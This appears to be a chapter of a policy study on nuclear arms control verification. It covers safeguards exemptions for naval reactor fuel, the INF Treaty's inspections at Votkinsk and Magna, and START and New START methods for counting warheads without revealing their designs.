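ABACC shows that former rivals can tolerate each other's inspectors even in sensitive nuclear plants. It is weaker evidence that the technology itself made this possible, because Argentina and Brazil had decided to end their competition before they let the inspectors in, and ABACC helped each of them prove that it had. The arrangement also has limits. In 2005 neither country had accepted the Additional Protocol, and Brazil's existing agreement did not bring Resende under safeguards until nuclear material arrived there.

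### Uranium that leaves safeguards for a submarine

The dispute at Resende was about what inspectors could see inside a plant, but with a nuclear-powered submarine they may be unable to see the nuclear material at all.

The NPT forbids countries without nuclear weapons to make nuclear explosives, but it does not forbid every military use of nuclear energy. In the 1960s, when governments were negotiating the treaty, Italy and the Netherlands were interested in nuclear-powered naval vessels. A submarine reactor is military but not a bomb, and no navy wanted foreign inspectors on board. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement, therefore lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for such a purpose. It sets the following conditions:

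- The state must tell the agency what it intends to do. It must confirm that the use does not break an earlier promise to keep the material in peaceful use, and that it won't make the material into an explosive.
- The state and the agency must agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
- The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards.
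- Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The agency's agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedures and reporting. It must not involve approving the military activity or receiving classified information about it. The state could therefore tell the agency how much uranium a submarine contains without ever letting inspectors look inside the reactor.

The gap may last for decades, but the IAEA estimates that a well-prepared state could turn the fuel into bomb parts within weeks or months.

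Checking the fuel when it comes back partly solves the problem, but it creates another disclosure problem. A reactor consumes a little over a gram of uranium-235 for each megawatt-day of heat it produces. If it has consumed 100 kilograms, it has produced roughly 80,000 megawatt-days, an average of 20 megawatts for about 11 years. An inspector needs this information to tell whether the missing uranium was consumed in the reactor or used in a bomb, but an enemy could use it to work out how hard and how often the submarine ran.

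Civil nuclear energy is easier to inspect because it is isolated from military systems. Submarine reactors largely lack that isolation, since they sit inside a weapons platform whose movements, noise and endurance are among a navy's closest secrets. Negotiators can still protect these secrets by having inspectors check the uranium only before it enters the reactor and after it comes out, but they then have to rely on something other than inspection for the years in between.

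### Australia, Brazil and South Korea in 2026

No state has yet used paragraph 14. By November 2026, three states were preparing to use it or a similar clause, and each had its own item on the agenda of the IAEA's board, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Сессия Совета управляющих МАГАТЭ начнется в Вене в среду* (2026).

| | Reactor and fuel | Expected date | Talks with the IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
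| Australia | Complete reactors from the United States or Britain | First Australian-built boat in the early 2040s | Continuing, no arrangement yet |
| Brazil | Reactor and fuel made in Brazil | First boat in 2038 | Continuing, with checks at a prototype reactor |
| South Korea | Small reactor, with fuel enriched to below 20 percent | First launch in the mid-2030s | Early stage, continuing in 2027 |

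Australia announced its plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines in September 2021 as part of AUKUS, its security partnership with Britain and the United States. It will get the reactors as sealed, welded units, so it won't have to make or handle the fuel. Secretly diverting the fuel would be harder as a result, because someone would have to cut open a reactor and then process the fuel. But the fuel is more worrying than Brazil's or South Korea's, because American and British submarines use highly enriched uranium.

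In the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), the director general, Rafael Grossi, says the agency and Australia were discussing advance notice, verification before the material enters the arrangement, the arrangement's duration, and when safeguards resume. Inspectors had already visited a naval base and the planned construction site and taken environmental samples. These visits can establish what normal activity looks like before any submarine fuel arrives, but they can't show what will happen to the fuel later.

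The three partners' own treaty, which entered into force on 17 January 2025, allows Britain and the United States to transfer nuclear material to Australia only once Australia has its arrangement with the IAEA, as the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, explained that year. Further talks took place in Australia in March 2026, and the mission said afterwards that they were continuing.

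Brazil's four-way agreement with Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA provides for "special procedures" for submarine fuel, whereas Australia's provides for safeguards to stop applying. Brazil will also make its own fuel, in plants under IAEA and ABACC safeguards. Inspectors can follow the uranium through these plants, but they face the ordinary difficulties of measuring loose material, which a welded reactor avoids.

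Grossi's companion report on Brazil, also titled *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), shows the agency looking, before the equipment is in place, for ways to inspect it without revealing secrets. Brazil told the agency which information was classified, and the agency proposed measures tailored to protect it. In September 2024, inspectors tried out a special procedure for checking the design of the prototype reactor that Brazil is building on land. Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna, in *IAEA11月理事会(議題5(e) 海軍原子力推進(ブラジル))ステートメント* (2025), said that the talks had since sped up. Petrov (2026), in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*, reports that the submarine is 13 years late.

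South Korea announced its nuclear submarine project in May 2026. It has American consent to use uranium enriched to below 20 percent, according to The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026). In June it told the IAEA it wanted an arrangement under the same clause as Australia. In his first report on the project, in November, Grossi expressed satisfaction with South Korea's cooperation, according to 이's *李 정부 '핵추진잠수함' 청신호?* (2026).

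### The quarrel over precedent

Critics worry less that Australia will build a bomb than that other countries will copy its arrangement. An InDepthNews analysis argues that the terms for Australia and Brazil will affect every country without nuclear weapons that later wants a nuclear submarine. It accuses the AUKUS partners of first trying to set the standard by themselves and relenting only under international criticism. A less trusted government could invoke the same clause, withdraw uranium from inspection and cite military secrecy when anyone asked to see it.

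South Korea has made this hypothetical worry a practical one. Rauf (2026), a former IAEA official, recalls that the country once conducted unreported enrichment and plutonium experiments, which the agency's head called "a matter of serious concern" in 2004. But the agency has concluded every year since 2007 that all of South Korea's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

The AUKUS partners reply that the drafters of the NPT foresaw naval reactors and that paragraph 14 exists for them. In a joint statement published by the Australian Mission in Vienna, they add that the IAEA will be able to meet its technical objectives throughout a submarine's life. The clause is a fairly good answer to the legal objection, but the practical one remains, because whether the agency can meet its objectives depends on terms that Australia and the agency have not finished negotiating.

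The two sides also disagree about the board's role. Critics fear that the agency's staff and Australia will settle the terms between themselves. The partners call this unfounded, because Grossi has promised to send the finished arrangement to the board for "appropriate action". That phrase leaves open whether the board would have to approve the arrangement or could just take note of it. The argument had become routine by September 2026, when Britain again used its right of reply on the partners' behalf (FCDO, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026).

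## The INF Treaty: from inspections anywhere to a guarded factory gate

Safeguards on uranium stop once it enters a submarine, because governments don't want foreign inspectors near their weapons. Yet in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open missile bases to each other's inspectors and to let them live for years beside a missile plant. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

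### Missiles on trucks

The Soviet SS-20 alarmed Western Europe more than any other missile. It was launched from a large vehicle and could carry three warheads about 5,000 kilometres. *Overview of the INF Negotiations*, a history by the US arms control agency that Staples (1988) circulated, lists at least 396 SS-20 launchers at Soviet bases in January 1985. By then NATO had begun deploying two American missiles in response, the Pershing II and a ground-launched cruise missile.

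Earlier treaties could rely on satellites because silos don't move. SS-20 launchers did move, so two photographs taken in different places on different days, each showing ten launchers, might show the same ten or twenty in all. The launchers could also move at night, as Coe and Vaynman point out. Even a perfect count of launchers would not have given the number of missiles, because crews could reload a launcher. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 654 SS-20s, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the official history of the American inspection agency.

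### "Anytime, anywhere"

According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States first demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections during the first round of talks, which the Soviet delegation walked out of in November 1983. Inspectors would have had almost free access to any site connected with missiles. Moscow refused because it believed inspectors would "discover the strengths, weaknesses, and vital characteristics of Soviet weapons".

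The United States presented a detailed plan only on 12 March 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Proposes Permanent Monitoring of Missile Sites*, it wanted to station monitors permanently at missile factories in both countries and to inspect other sites at short notice if questions arose. At that point each side expected to keep 100 warheads, enough for 33 SS-20s, so finding one SS-20 would not have proved a violation. Inspectors would have had to show that the Soviet Union had more than 33.

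To the Americans' surprise, the Soviets accepted the principle. In April the Soviet negotiator Obukhov called for "verification and inspection everywhere" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Rejects New Soviet Proposal*). The same month, Gorbachev offered US Secretary of State George Shultz more thorough verification than Washington was prepared for, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2019).

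The draft treaty that Soviet negotiators presented on 27 April would have opened private factories and American bases in other countries to inspection. But according to Staples' overview, it left out suspect sites and any check of the initial declarations, and the negotiators could not explain important parts of it. The American agency prepared the overview for senators considering the treaty, so it had reason to present the Americans as the more serious party. The National Security Archive, using documents from both sides, concludes that the Soviets were willing to go further than the Americans. Gorbachev may have decided faster than his negotiators could draft the rules.

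### Why Soviet leaders worried less

Coe and Vaynman draw on memoirs and Politburo accounts to explain the change. They argue that Soviet political leaders came to believe the armed forces' secrecy did more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. In this view, inspectors might embarrass the generals but would learn little that could help the United States win a war.

Khrushchev had also thought that inspectors would discover weakness, so he kept them out. His successors could risk more embarrassment because the two countries now had roughly equal strategic forces. An American officer who found a badly run missile depot in 1988 would not have concluded that the Soviet Union was open to attack.

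The leaders also had other reasons to want a treaty. On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to Gorbachev, urged him to negotiate on these missiles separately from long-range weapons and missile defence. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his memorandum, he argued mainly from American politics. Reagan was weakened by scandal and had less than two years left in office, so Yakovlev thought Moscow needed to make a bold offer soon. The Soviet military feared the American missiles in Europe because they could reach Soviet targets quickly.

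A leader who wants a treaty for such reasons has a motive to play down the risks of inspection. Egel and Vaynman argue that leaders decide how much secrecy they need, and the Soviet change of mind therefore fits their argument at least as well as it fits the idea that technology determines that need. The American side is harder to explain by political will, because Reagan wanted the treaty too.

### The retreat of August 1987

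On 25 August American negotiators in Geneva presented a much narrower plan. It dropped the permanent monitors at factories and sharply limited inspections of suspect sites.

The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* that the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy had all demanded limits to prevent surprise inspections in places where visitors might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapons technology. Britain and West Germany objected to inspections near their own sensitive bases. A Pentagon official told Time magazine that the thought of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". Time also reported that some hard-liners had backed the original demand for inspections anywhere to force Moscow to reject a treaty.

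The State Department denied that it had softened its position. Its spokeswoman said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* that Gorbachev had agreed in July to eliminate all the missiles, which made cheating easier to detect. This argument is reasonable, because under a total ban a single SS-20 is a violation, and a country that can't test or build the missile will struggle to keep a hidden force in working order.

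But suspect-site inspections are still useful under a total ban, because any missiles left after a country destroys the ones it declared must be at undeclared sites. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the change was mainly due to objections from the agencies and allies, and secondarily to the total ban. Even the arms control agency acknowledged in its overview that Washington weighed the benefits of inspecting suspect sites against giving the Soviets access to sensitive facilities and private property in the United States.

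The reversal is some of the strongest evidence for the disclosure argument. The United States had demanded this access for years, but it backed away once the Soviet Union seemed likely to agree. Its officials were worried about what inspectors might see besides banned missiles, which the United States had no known plan to hide.

### The inspections in the treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It provided for several kinds of inspection:

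| Inspection | Purpose | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Compare each site with the initial declaration | July and August 1988 |
| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles and launchers | No annual quota |
| Close-out | Confirm that a site has given up its banned missiles and equipment | After the host reports that it has finished |
| Short-notice | Look for banned missiles at current and former missile sites | 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, 10 a year for the last five |
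| Permanent post | Check what leaves one missile plant | Up to 30 inspectors, for up to 13 years |

The quotas in Article XI of the *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (U.S. State Department, 1987) add up to 185 short-notice inspections for each side. A White House summary held by the Reagan Library (1988) describes the inspection period as the three years of missile destruction plus ten more years.

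The declarations covered 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones, some of them in allied countries. Soviet negotiators at first wanted inspectors only to count the missiles the host showed them, while the Americans wanted inspectors to search for any it had not shown. The final rules allowed such searches, but only within the declared sites.

The treaty's Inspection Protocol, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, limits searches by size. Inspectors may look inside a building, vehicle or container only if it is large enough to hold a banned missile, one of its stages, or its launcher or support equipment. They may measure a smaller container from the outside but can't ask to open it, so they can't search a filing cabinet or a box of electronics. They may look at a banned missile and measure it, but not take it apart. They may bring an instant camera, but only the escorts may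 use it, and each side gets a copy of every picture.

The isolation of nuclear energy had made this easier for civil inspectors. Missile bases and plants were not isolated in this way, since they also held weapons that the treaty allowed. Negotiators used the size rule instead, which worked because the banned objects were several metres long, while many of the secrets around them were much smaller.

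### A missile that looked like another

The American plan of August 1987 did not include inspectors at factory gates. The idea returned because of the SS-25, a Soviet intercontinental missile that also travelled on a truck. The treaty allowed it because its range was well over 5,500 kilometres. In October the Soviet Union disclosed that the first stages of the SS-20 and the SS-25 were "outwardly similar, though not interchangeable". A stage is a section of a missile with its own rocket motor, which drops away when its fuel is spent. Because the first stages looked alike, the Soviet Union could have gone on making SS-20s while claiming to make SS-25s.

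Soviet negotiators themselves proposed a solution, which was to let Americans monitor the gate of the plant at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Ural Mountains. The plant had assembled SS-20s and now assembled SS-25s. In return, Soviet inspectors would monitor Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Harahan explains that the United States offered Magna for the sake of reciprocity. The United States had no permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so it gave access to Magna mostly in exchange for access to Votkinsk.

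The first inspection teams arrived at both plants on 2 July 1988. They could watch the gates and patrol the fences but could not go inside. At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week, and the Soviets could inspect only cargo at least as large as the first stage of a Pershing II, which was 3.68 metres long. The head of the American inspection agency said its escorts would make sure that the Soviet inspectors "do what they have to, but no more".

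At Votkinsk the inspectors had a harder task. SS-25s left by rail inside sealed canisters, and an SS-20 would have fitted into a canister and railcar of much the same size and weight. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage of the SS-20 was 2.87 metres long and that of the SS-25 was 3.07 metres, a difference of 20 centimetres. The procedure at the gate was as follows:

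1. Before a shipment reaches the gate, the Soviets declare whether it is big and heavy enough to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage, and whether it contains a missile or stage of at least that size.
2. The inspectors may weigh and measure any vehicle. If it is too small or too light, it leaves.
3. If a large vehicle supposedly carries something other than a missile, and the inspectors find a container inside that could hold one, the Soviets have to show that it doesn't.
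4. If the vehicle carries a missile, the inspectors measure the canister from the outside and may X-ray it.
5. Eight times a year, the inspectors may have a canister opened and measure the stages inside. The missile stays in the canister.

Opening eight canisters a year would deter some cheating, but inspectors could easily miss a violation. Suppose 80 canisters leave the factory in a year and five hold SS-20s. If inspectors choose eight at random, they have about a 42 percent chance of opening at least one of the five. With ten hidden SS-20s, the chance is 67 percent. Detection would depend far less on chance if inspectors could X-ray every canister.

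### X-rays at the gate, neutrons at the base

The American X-ray system was called CargoScan. A cable pulled the railcar slowly between an X-ray source and a detector. Because dense material absorbs more X-rays, the image showed where a stage began and ended.

A detailed picture of the whole SS-25 would have been valuable to American weapons engineers, since it was one of the most modern Soviet missiles. The inspectors only needed to tell it apart from an SS-20, so they used CargoScan to measure the length and diameter of the second stage. The protocol also allowed the Americans to X-ray only those containers leaving the plant that the Soviets had declared to hold a large missile or stage.

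Inspectors faced the same question at former SS-20 bases, which they could still visit after the Soviets converted them to the SS-25. If the Soviets declared that a canister there held an SS-25, inspectors could not open it, but they could hold a radiation detector against it. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons, many of which pass through the canister wall. The three warheads of an SS-20 produce a different pattern of neutron counts along the canister than the single warhead of an SS-25.

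Each method let inspectors check one feature of the missile while most of its design stayed hidden. A simple neutron count also reveals much less than a detailed radiation measurement. Neutron counts are no use at a factory gate, because missiles leave the plant without their warheads, and they cannot measure the length of a rocket stage. X-rays of the second stage can, though they reveal nothing about warheads.

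The United States also obtained a check that needed no inspectors. Up to six times a year, it could ask the Soviets to open the sliding roofs of the garages at an SS-25 base and bring the missiles out for American satellites to photograph. Morić and Korda similarly propose opening silo doors for a passing satellite.

### The railcar of March 1990

CargoScan was not ready when the treaty took effect. The two governments settled detailed rules for it in December 1989, and the Americans finished installing it in January 1990. In late February Soviet officials raised objections about radiation safety, the operating procedures and the storage of images on magnetic tape. The objection to storage was plausibly about disclosure, since analysts in Washington could study a stored image for years. Harahan, who relies mostly on American sources, doesn't say how much each objection mattered in Moscow.

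On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it, and the Soviets refused. The railcar then sat in a building in the American compound for eight days while officials in both capitals discussed what to do. On the evening of 9 March, the Soviets announced that they were taking it away. Peterson protested and asked them to open the canister, which they did. Two more missiles left that day without an X-ray.

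Secretary of State James Baker lodged a formal protest, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without making the system less useful for the treaty. The system was working by the end of March, 22 months after the treaty entered into force.

The Soviets' willingness to open the canister suggests that they weren't hiding an SS-20 in it. They let the Americans see the end of the missile but resisted a machine that would record its interior. This behaviour fits well with Vaynman's argument that a host needs to control what an instrument collects. The dispute shows that much was still unsettled after the two sides accepted imaging in principle in 1987.

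### What the treaty achieved

By the middle of 1991 the two countries had destroyed all the missiles they had declared. The National Security Archive gives the following totals:

| | Intermediate-range | Shorter-range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 889 | 957 | 1,846 |
| United States | 677 | 169 | 846 |

The Soviet total included 239 SS-23s, which Moscow insisted had a range of only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit. Gorbachev gave them up anyway, which angered some of his generals.

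Inspectors carried out more than 150 baseline inspections in the first eight weeks. The right to inspect lasted until the end of May 2001, but the ban on the missiles had no end date. By 2001, Russia and other successor states had taken over the Soviet Union's obligations.

### The dispute after the inspectors left

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a prohibited range. It later identified the missile as the 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8. The treaty allowed a country to test a cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was not meant for use on land. In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said that Russia had used this exception to hide a violation. According to Coats, Russia had first launched the missile from a fixed launcher and flown it well beyond 500 kilometres, then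 launched it from a mobile launcher and flown it a shorter distance.

According to the Carnegie Moscow Center, Russia cited the exception to argue that its tests had been legal. It gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. In October 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the treaty, which ended on 2 August 2019.

The inspections that ended in 2001 would probably not have found the missile even if they had continued. Short-notice teams could visit only sites on the treaty's lists, and the Americans at Votkinsk were watching a plant that made ballistic missiles. Russia could have developed a new cruise missile elsewhere without either group noticing. Access to suspect sites might have helped, but the United States had given up that right in August 1987 to protect its own secrets. Even with that access, Russia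 could have delayed a visit or moved the missile.

During the ratification debate, the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* defined effective verification as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. American intelligence detected the violation, a Russian missile, years before the treaty ended, so detection was not the main failure. But Washington could not persuade Russia to give up the missile. It also took years to persuade some of its allies that the missile broke the treaty, partly because it kept much of its evidence secret to protect its sources.

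Inspectors could have helped more with this second problem. The host and the visitors both sign an inspection report, so either government can cite the measurements in a dispute without exposing a spy or a satellite. By the time of the dispute, however, the two sides had only diplomatic meetings. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's canister outside Moscow, but the United States stayed away, saying that a stationary exhibit could not prove how far the missile flew. That objection would have applied to many inspections too, because a cruise missile's range depends on its engine and fuel, which inspectors can't judge from outside. Both governments also had reasons to leave the treaty that were unrelated to verification, including the growing missile forces of China and other countries the treaty did not bind.

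The end date assured both hosts that foreign inspectors would not stay beside their missile plants forever, although the negotiating records don't show how much either side needed that assurance. The date also made sense for the danger the negotiators had in mind, a hidden stock of SS-20s or Pershings, because those missiles would become less reliable every year without new parts or test flights. But the treaty also banned missiles that nobody had designed yet, and the end date offered no protection against those.

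## START and New START: counting warheads without seeing them

The INF Treaty banned whole classes of missile, so finding even one would have proved a violation. The treaties on long-range weapons let each side keep hundreds of missiles, so monitors had to count them and, later, the warheads they carried.

### Why SALT needed no inspectors

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed a freeze on the number and characteristics of American and Soviet long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. To check it, the United States wanted inspectors at missile factories and observers at space launches. The Soviet Union refused, and the freeze was never agreed. Yet in 1972 the two governments signed SALT I, which froze their missile launchers for five years without inspectors.

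Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the fact that missiles had become easier to tell from space rockets. The dates somewhat favour the second explanation. American satellites had photographed Soviet missile sites since 1960, and by 1964 analysts had a fair idea of how many missiles were there. Sharper pictures would have helped less while missiles and space rockets still shared boosters and launch sites.

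Both explanations leave out a change in what the two sides agreed to limit. The 1964 plan would have frozen production, which happens inside factories where satellites can't see it. SALT I limited silos and submarine launch tubes, but not spare missiles in storage or the number of warheads on each missile. Negotiators avoided inspections partly by not limiting things that would have required them. Both countries then put several warheads on many of their missiles, and their arsenals grew without breaking the agreement.

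### Warheads on paper and warheads on the missile

START, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. It assigned a number of warheads to each launcher, which gave an upper limit and not necessarily a true count, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. A missile listed with eight warheads usually counted as eight even if it carried four.

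This raised the question of how many warheads to assign to a new missile. A country could have built a very large one and declared that it carried a single warhead. The treaty text, reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, therefore sets a minimum for most new types:

minimum number of warheads = 0.4 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on the missile, rounded down

Throw-weight is roughly the weight that a missile can send towards its targets, including the re-entry vehicles and the platform that releases them. The minimum number of warheads counted for a missile is 40 percent of its throw-weight divided by the weight of one re-entry vehicle, rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and re-entry vehicles of 300 kilograms would therefore count as carrying at least five warheads (1,600 ÷ 300 = 5.3).

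Under the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol*, inspectors checked that a missile carried no more warheads than its type allowed. New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each missile, so inspectors had to check that their count equaled the number declared for that particular missile.

The new rule made it easier for a country to reduce its forces on paper, because it could remove warheads and keep the missiles. Lewis (2009), in *Lugar on START Verification*, notes that the United States had largely done this, while Russia had eliminated missiles. The United States could therefore put back many more warheads than Russia could. Russia was then complaining about inspections that checked actual warhead numbers, but Lewis suspected that its real concern was the American ability to put warheads back. The complaint is therefore weak evidence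 that Russia feared what inspectors would see.

### When a cover hides too much

A cover has to hide the shape of a warhead while letting an inspector see that there is only one underneath. START required only that covers not "hamper" the inspectors' count, and that inspectors be allowed to look at the covers beforehand and measure the hard ones. By 2005 the United States was complaining that some Russian covers were too large for its inspectors to be sure how many warheads were underneath.

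New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* is more specific. Each re-entry vehicle must have its own cover, or its own cone on a shared base. The annex distinguishes three kinds:

- A hard cover has a fixed shape, and inspectors may measure it before the crew puts it on.
- A soft cover has no fixed shape, so the crew must first show inspectors its general form.
- A combined cover has a hard frame under a soft skin, and inspectors may measure the height and base of the assembled cover.

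These measurements limit what a cover can conceal. If the base of a hard cover is 60 centimetres wide, two re-entry vehicles with 50-centimetre bases can't fit side by side under it.

The crew might also remove warheads while preparing the missile out of sight. Inspectors may search the room or vehicle before and after the work, and watch or seal the exits during it. If the crew lifts the whole front section out of the silo, inspectors may look into the silo to check that nothing remains. START gave two inspectors one minute for this, and New START gives each inspector in a small group three minutes.

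Like the size rule in the INF Treaty, the covers set an artificial limit on what inspectors can learn. They hide the design of the warheads but not the number on the missile, which the two governments had decided to disclose.

### A radiation test for everything except warheads

The front of a missile may carry objects that are not warheads but look like them under a cover. START inspectors already had a neutron detector in their kit, according to U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol*. In New START's missile inspections, the host may use one to show that such an object is not nuclear:

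1. The crew moves the object at least 50 metres from the missile. It may also leave the object in place and use shields to block neutrons from the warheads beside it.
2. Well away from the missile, an escort takes two readings of the natural background and averages them. Call the result B.
3. For an object that the crew has moved, the two sides calculate a threshold of B + 4√B and round it up.
4. The inspectors choose a point on the object, and the escort takes two readings there.
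5. If their average is no higher than the threshold, the object passes.

With a background of 100 counts, the threshold is 140. Natural radiation varies randomly, but under the usual statistical assumptions a harmless object would exceed the threshold less than once in 10,000 tests. The plutonium in a warhead would normally push the count well above the threshold. The method is much less sensitive to highly enriched uranium, which gives off few neutrons.

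The inspectors may watch, but the escort handles the detector, which counts neutrons without measuring their energy. If the object fails the test, the two sides record that in the inspection report, and the inspectors can't use the detector to investigate further. The treaty gives them no right to measure a warhead, so the test carries little risk of exposing a design. Without that right, they also can't confirm that the objects counted as warheads are real. This matters little for a limit on deployed warheads, because a country that displayed decoys as warheads would only use up its own allowance.

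### Flight-test data

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration and fuel consumption to the ground. The other side can use these measurements, called telemetry, to estimate how much the missile can carry. Suppose the platform at the front releases a re-entry vehicle, and the platform's acceleration rises from 2 to 2.5 metres per second squared while its thrust stays the same. Its mass must have fallen by a fifth, because acceleration equals thrust divided by mass. The other side can also count the releases.

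START's counting rule used throw-weight and the weight of re-entry vehicles, so the treaty required both sides, with some exceptions, to broadcast missile telemetry without encryption and hand over recordings. But the same data reveal how well a new missile works, including details unrelated to warhead limits.

By 2009 Russia wanted relief from this rule. Lewis explains that Russia was testing new missiles, while the United States mostly tested old ones, so Russia was giving away more than it received. For a similar reason, it wanted to end American monitoring at Votkinsk, which START had continued after the INF inspections. The United States had stopped producing the Peacekeeper missile, so Russian inspectors no longer had a comparable factory to watch.

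Some American officials also disliked open telemetry. The United States used old Minuteman II missiles in its missile-defence tests, and the officials worried that Russia could learn about the interceptors from the missiles' signals.

New START dropped the permanent monitors and reduced the telemetry exchange to an equal number of launches by each side, at most five a year. Inspectors now counted the warheads on individual missiles, so verification no longer required telemetry to estimate how many a missile could carry. Lewis thought the old measures might not be essential for checking compliance but were "welcome forms of transparency". A host, however, has a reason to withhold information that monitors welcome but do not need.

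Telemetry supports the disclosure argument, but Coe and Vaynman's model has one host and one monitor, so it leaves out whether disclosure is mutual. Russia had accepted open telemetry when both countries were developing missiles. It objected in 2009 largely because the disclosure had become one-sided.

### Serial numbers and surprise visits

New START gave every missile and heavy bomber covered by the treaty a permanent serial number, called a unique identifier. The host applied it with its own technology and told the other side the number. For a missile in a canister, the number appeared on both the first stage and the canister, and inspectors could read it from a place that the escorts chose.

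The two sides also notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. They exchanged 1,800 notifications in the treaty's first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Together with regular data exchanges, these kept each side's list of the other's forces up to date. If inspectors found a missile whose serial number was not on the list, or found the same number at two bases, they would have evidence of a violation. Without serial numbers, a host could more easily pass off one missile as another.

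Inspectors could not open every missile, but the host did not know which one they would choose. New START allowed each side ten "Type One" inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight "Type Two" inspections at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). START had allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that a Type One inspection combined tasks that had previously taken two inspections.

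Suppose that a country has 450 deployed missiles and secretly adds two warheads to some of them. If the other side uses all ten Type One visits to open one missile chosen at random, its chances of finding a violation are:

| Missiles with extra warheads | Extra warheads | Chance in one year | Chance in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 | 18% | 45% |
| 45 | 90 | 65% | 96% |
| 225 | 450 | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

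A real programme would do somewhat worse, because some Type One visits went to bomber bases. Even so, a few random visits can protect a large agreement, because an addition large enough to matter would be very hard to hide from them. Eighteen extra warheads might escape notice for years, but they would add little to a force of about 1,500.

This calculation covers only missiles on the list. Inspectors had no right to search the country for others, so each side relied on satellites and spies to find undeclared bases. IAEA inspectors had faced the same problem in Iraq.

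### From regular visits to none

Senator Lugar, a Republican, cited 600 inspections under START in 2009. New START's inspections also went smoothly at first. Each country carried out all 18 of its inspections in the first year. By October of the second year, the United States had completed 14 and Russia 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*.

The United States and Russia had carried out 328 New START inspections when the pandemic halted them in March 2020. Full quotas over nine years would have totaled 324, so both sides had used nearly all the visits available to them rather than treating inspections as a danger to be minimized.

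The two governments extended the treaty for five years in 2021, but the inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, saying that flight bans and visa rules denied its own inspectors equal access. It then called off a November meeting of the treaty's joint commission and, according to the Arms Control Association, refused to set a new date because of American rhetoric and actions over the war in Ukraine. On 31 January 2023 the United States for the first time accused Russia of violating the treaty (Axios, *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty*, 2023).

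Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation. He argued that the West was helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect Russian defence sites as well. This is a clear example of the trade-off between transparency and security, since a state that helps an enemy choose targets could use what it learns from inspecting a base to help plan attacks.

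The timing weakens the argument. Ukrainian drones first struck the bomber bases in December 2022, four months after Russia had barred the inspectors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the suspension merely confirmed existing Russian policy. Russia may have feared inspections more as the war went on, but it also had a political reason to withhold something Washington wanted.

Russia said it would continue to observe the treaty's numerical limits. By March it had stopped sending notifications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called the suspension legally invalid and announced countermeasures, including withholding American notifications and flight-test data.

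The United States could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but it knew less about warheads. In March 2022 Russia had declared 1,474 warheads on 526 deployed missiles and bombers, which was 76 below the limit of 1,550. In January 2025 the State Department said that Russia might have gone slightly over the limit during 2024, but the United States could no longer send inspectors to check.

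### After the treaty

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump had turned down Putin's offer to keep observing its main limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of a handshake deal to stay within the limits for six months while the two sides talked.

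Such a deal would have lacked both inspections and the shared definitions needed to make a limit of 1,550 warheads meaningful. Lewis said that, without a treaty, each government could decide for itself what counted as a deployed weapon. He also expected that American submarines might carry more warheads to sea and that Russia would have no way to know.

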